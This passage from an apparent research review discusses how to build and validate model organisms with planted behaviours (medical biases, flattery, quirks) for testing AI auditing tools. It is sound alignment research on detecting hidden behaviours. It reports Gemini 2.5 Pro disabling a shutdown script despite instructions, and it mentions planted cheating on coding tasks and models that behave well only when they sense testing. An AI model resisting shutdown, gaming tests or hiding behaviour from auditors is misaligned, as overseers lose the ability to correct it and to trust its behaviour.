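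Some of the note's other evidence is weaker. It reports that the Qwen models' written reasoning often broke down, but one of AuditBench's creators replied that they had trained these models without reasoning and that their main results came from Llama. Another commenter thought a drop in instruction-following was to be expected in models trained to flatter or to speak in verse. The leaks are stronger evidence because an auditor can exploit them. A group of independent researchers described having the models complete many openings, then selecting the completions to which a trusted reference model assigned much lower probability than the altered model did. They reported that an auditor given these completions identified 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average. A model that is really hiding something would presumably not leak its training documents, so this success may not carry over.

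### Why damage can also hide a behaviour

A badly made testbed can make white-box tools look too good, because narrow training leaves extra traces. The reanalysis suggests that it can also make them look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 19 of the OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained to have harmless quirks. The logit lens, applied without a reference model, put more probability on quirk-related words in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.92).

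This correlation comes mostly from a difference between training methods. Models trained with DPO usually had both more knowledge and clearer logit-lens readings than those trained by imitation, so DPO may make quirks easier to read for reasons unrelated to damage. The activation oracles showed no significant correlation with any of the criteria. The results therefore don't show that healthier models are easier to read in general.

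The Pando models allow a better comparison, because each rule has an old model and a new one. Where retraining restored more knowledge and chat ability, the logit lens tended to improve more. Changes in the four measured scores together explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. In one pair, the word "BMW" rose from an average rank of 22.6 to 7.9 in the readings for cars that the model rejected for being BMWs. An investigator using the old model's readings usually found a rule based only on price, and was right on about 56% of new cases. With the new model's readings, it usually found that the brand mattered too, and was right on about 74–77%.

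Comparing models trained on the same rule turned out to be essential. Among the original Pando models, nearly every method did better on the more capable ones, including an investigator that saw only ten of the model's decisions and never used the model. The model's chat ability can't have helped that investigator. It did better because simple rules are both easier to guess and less damaging to train into a model. A study that compared models with different rules without noticing this would have credited the models' capability for results that came from simpler rules.

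Damage could also weaken the black-box baseline. When the researchers prefilled one of the original Pando models with its decision and "because", it gave no reason, while its retrained counterpart gave one. Across all 80 pairs, however, improvements in chat ability did not predict improvements in prefilling. So the same flaw in a testbed may hurt one tool, help another and leave a third unaffected, which makes it hard to correct the scores afterwards.

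### Averaging back towards the original

Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original weights, W₁ for the weights after training, and q for the fraction of the change to keep. If training moved a weight from 0.40 to 0.50, q = 0.8 gives 0.48. At q = 1 the model has the full behaviour and all the side effects, and at q = 0 it is the original model.

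Lowering q is useful only if the side effects fade sooner than the behaviour. They seem to in some cases, perhaps because a model strongly biased towards the planted answer will still give it when the bias is a little weaker. In one model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias appeared in 72% of relevant answers at q = 1 and about 75% at q = 0.8. It fell below the researchers' 60% minimum only when q reached about 0.6. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's, and its reasoning became indistinguishable from the original's.

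That model belongs to a suite based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with three medical biases. The other two are giving women a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis and giving Asian patients low doses. The researchers trained the models only on the final answers, so that any reasoning would be the model's own. They produced 603 candidates and kept the 163 that showed the bias often enough with the trigger and rarely enough without it.

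| Training method | Candidates kept | Medical accuracy retained (age / race / gender) | Natural reasoning (age / race / gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 24 of 72 | 74.1% / 89.1% / 79.1% | 95.0% / 91.4% / 94.2% |
| SFT with chat data | 13 of 72 | 71.2% / 85.8% / 95.7% | 80.4% / 75.9% / 78.5% |
| DPO | 34 of 72 | 87.5% / 98.8% / 96.0% | 97.0% / 95.3% / 96.3% |
| DPO with chat data | 34 of 72 | 93.5% / 99.8% / 97.7% | 88.4% / 88.7% / 93.5% |
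| DPO, averaged back | 58 of 315 | 92.1% / 98.0% / 96.9% | 96.3% / 98.2% / 96.2% |

DPO clearly preserved medical accuracy better than imitation did. Averaging helped much less. It gave the best combined score on each bias, but on race and gender it beat DPO alone by half a percentage point or less. The method labeled DPO also adds a term to standard DPO that rewards the preferred answer directly. Without this term, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63% to 17%, so anyone who follows the advice should include it.

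The researchers advise against mixing in chat data, which Minder and colleagues found weakens the traces of narrow training. In all six comparisons, mixing made the reasoning less natural, partly because the models picked up the chat data's formatting. With one dataset, 11.1% of the models' solutions used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model. But DPO with chat data retained the most medical accuracy on all three biases, so the advice depends on whether natural reasoning or medical accuracy matters more. These models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so the experiment could not show whether mixing removes them. Chat data written by the original model itself might avoid the formatting problem.

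### What the medical models showed about auditing

An investigator agent then audited all 163 models. For each model, it started with ten answers and could ask further questions. It had either no tool or one of three white-box tools: an SAE, steering towards honesty, or the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for what later layers do to an activation. A judge graded the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

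All three tools helped on the race bias, but none helped on the age bias, where steering lowered the average grade by 0.21. Race was already the easiest bias to find without tools, and age the hardest. Race appeared in the reasoning behind 79% of the models' biased answers, but age in only 9%. The tools therefore helped with a bias that the models' written reasoning usually revealed already.

In one audit, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The agent concluded that the model was biased towards lithium for bipolar disorder, and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

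The proposed criteria did not predict these results in a consistent direction. For the race bias, models with better medical accuracy had more relevant Jacobian-lens readings (a correlation of 0.49), but for the gender bias, models with better chat ability had less relevant ones (−0.40). A developer therefore can't use the criteria to tell how much a testbed overstates or understates a tool's performance.

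The criteria also compare a model organism only with the model it came from, so it could match the original on every score and still hold its bias in a different form from a model that picked up the same bias in ordinary training. Arcadia Alignment and Wang, Bau and Wallace both warn against training models just to score well on such checks. The checks are better used to rule out obviously damaged models than to certify the rest as realistic.

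### Several recipes at the same strength

Nobody knows which training method best imitates a natural fault, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made by many methods and from more than one base model, and giving little weight to the result on any single model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend the same, after finding that tools that helped on some of their models hurt on others.

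The versions of each behaviour also need to show it about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues got nearly all their versions to within six percentage points of the integrated-DPO one. Measuring the rate that precisely takes a lot of sampling. If the true rate is p, the number of independent answers needed for a standard error of s is

n = p(1 − p) / s²

Estimating a rate of 30% with a standard error of two points requires n = 0.21 / 0.0004 = 525 samples. The medical suite used 50 test questions for each condition, which gives a standard error of about seven points near the 60% minimum. Some of the 163 models may therefore have passed by luck.

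Researchers should also check how often the behaviour appears when it shouldn't, because a model that mentions submarines in recipes, for example, is easy to catch. Szablewski and colleagues found that their directly trained models wrongly showed the behaviour in an average of 0.14% of answers. They did not plant the same behaviour at several strengths, which would show how much a tool's success depends on the behaviour being obvious.

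One suggested source of hard cases is models distilled from a DPO-trained teacher, which are cheap to make and which activation oracles rarely read correctly. But a testbed of only hard cases would be of little use for ranking tools. On AuditBench's hardest models, no tool clearly beat ordinary chat, and the scores were so close that they gave little evidence of which tool is best. A mix of difficulties would show which tools help and how quickly they stop helping as the cases get harder.

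### Equal budgets and separate models for development

Giving every method the same budget does little if none of them uses it up. In the medical audits, each request to a white-box tool took two of the agent's 15 turns. But without tools the agent averaged only 3.4 turns and never ran out, so this rule probably made little difference. Researchers could set the budget low enough that the agent must choose between using the tool and asking more questions, or report how success changes with the amount of budget used.

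The baseline should also get as much tuning as the tool. If researchers try 20 versions of an SAE report, they should try about 20 ways of prompting, and pick the best of each using models that they don't use for the final scores. This extends Kantamneni and colleagues' rule for choosing classifiers.

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours and had received only the milder training against confession. Those six behaviours also count towards the final averages. It would be better to develop tools on models that cover every training method but whose behaviours never appear in the final test. Otherwise the tools may be tuned to answers that recur in the test, or to models whose behaviours are unusually easy to detect.

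A tool that passes all of this still needs a final test on behaviour nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues' edited-prompt experiments are one source of such behaviour, and they include measured answers to check the tool against.

### Starting with the simplest method

Late in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a more general way to judge whether a tool is useful. Researchers pick a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then find a "proxy task" on current models that lets them measure progress towards it. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team's advice to try simple methods first is part of this approach.

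The team came to this view partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but nobody knew what a given improvement meant for practical use. It learned more from testing SAE probes on harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, which they recognised less well than ordinary probes did.

In another of its examples, the researchers needed no white-box tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When they added an instruction that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. They ended their investigation there, although Google DeepMind notes that other researchers later found some coding models that still resisted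 when given the same instruction.

The team recognises that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss every serious deception. Model organisms carry the same risk, and trying simple methods first does not remove it. Simple methods can also score well because of a flaw in the test, as the difference vectors did on narrowly trained models.

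Critics object to the approach itself. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that favouring work expected to be useful within ten years would discourage such discoveries. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, arguing that this makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that measuring both understanding and performance doesn't work in practice, because researchers end up pursuing performance.

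The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and thinks some researchers should do it, but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees that research should be grounded in real behaviour and data, but holds that each side misses something.

These objections apply more to using proxy tasks to choose what to study than to using them to test whether a finished tool works. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic does similar work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. A final check can also test understanding, for instance with the question of which small change to a prompt would stop a behaviour. An early method that fails the check might still lead to a better one, but an auditor has no reason to use it yet.

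### An example with 24 models

A fairly modest study could put most of these rules into practice. Suppose researchers plant three behaviours, using four training methods and two base models:

3 behaviours × 4 methods × 2 base models = 24 models

The behaviours could be flattery, which appears in most answers; favouring one company's staff, but only when they identify themselves; and cheating on impossible programming tasks. The training methods could be synthetic documents, example conversations, DPO with averaging, and distillation from a DPO-trained teacher. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B would be convenient base models because Karvonen and colleagues have already tested activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on both. Each could also be the other's teacher.

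The researchers would match the rates of each behaviour across its eight models and discard any damaged ones. They would then give every tool the same task on planted and unplanted behaviour, which is to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model does:

uplift = AUC with the tool − AUC without it, at the same cost

Using the same task matters because earlier comparisons changed the task and the model at the same time. The unplanted behaviours would come from the two unaltered base models, so the main remaining difference would be whether someone had planted the behaviour.

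If the tools that help most on planted behaviour also help most on unplanted behaviour, the testbed is useful for choosing between them. One way to measure this is the rank correlation, where d is the difference between a tool's two ranks and n is the number of tools:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five tools rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on planted behaviour and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on unplanted behaviour. Then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. This correlation is high, but 8 of the 120 possible orders would agree at least this well, so it would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers would need to test more tools or compare the sizes of the uplifts as well as their order. If every tool had an uplift near zero on unplanted behaviour, as in Karvonen and colleagues' study, the order there would be mostly noise, and the useful finding would be that the uplift had disappeared.

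They could also run ordinary audits of the 24 models, in which an agent has to name the behaviour. With five tools, a baseline and 16 runs of each per model, this would take 2,304 audits, about a fifth as many as AuditBench's 11,648. Suppose success rates are around 40% and a tool's true uplift varies between models with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of its average uplift would be

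√(15² + 17.3²) / √24 ≈ 4.7 points

The 17.3 comes from having only 16 runs with the tool and 16 without it on each model. Doubling the runs per model would reduce the standard error to about 4.0 points, while doubling the number of models would reduce it to about 3.3. So for the same number of audits, training more models is better than repeating audits on the same ones, if the researchers can afford the training.

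In the medical suite, 105 of the 288 models that were trained directly met the minimum standard, and the other candidates were made by averaging weights. At that rate, producing 24 usable models would probably take about 66 training runs, and matching their rates closely would take more. Another eight models for developing the tools would bring the total to about 88 runs. Testing the effects of edits costs about $2 per investigation, so 50 investigations on each of the 24 models would cost about $2,400. The unplanted side would cost little if the researchers could reuse Karvonen and colleagues' results. The training, audits and staff time would probably cost far more than the edits, and so would any SAE trained from scratch.

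The study would still cover only three planted behaviours, however many models it used. It would miss faults that arise early in training, and its base models are much weaker than the ones companies now sell. All the unplanted behaviours would be visible in the model's answers, because otherwise nobody could have measured how an edit changes them. A tool could therefore rank the same on both sets and still fail on a model that behaves well because it responds to signs that it is being tested.
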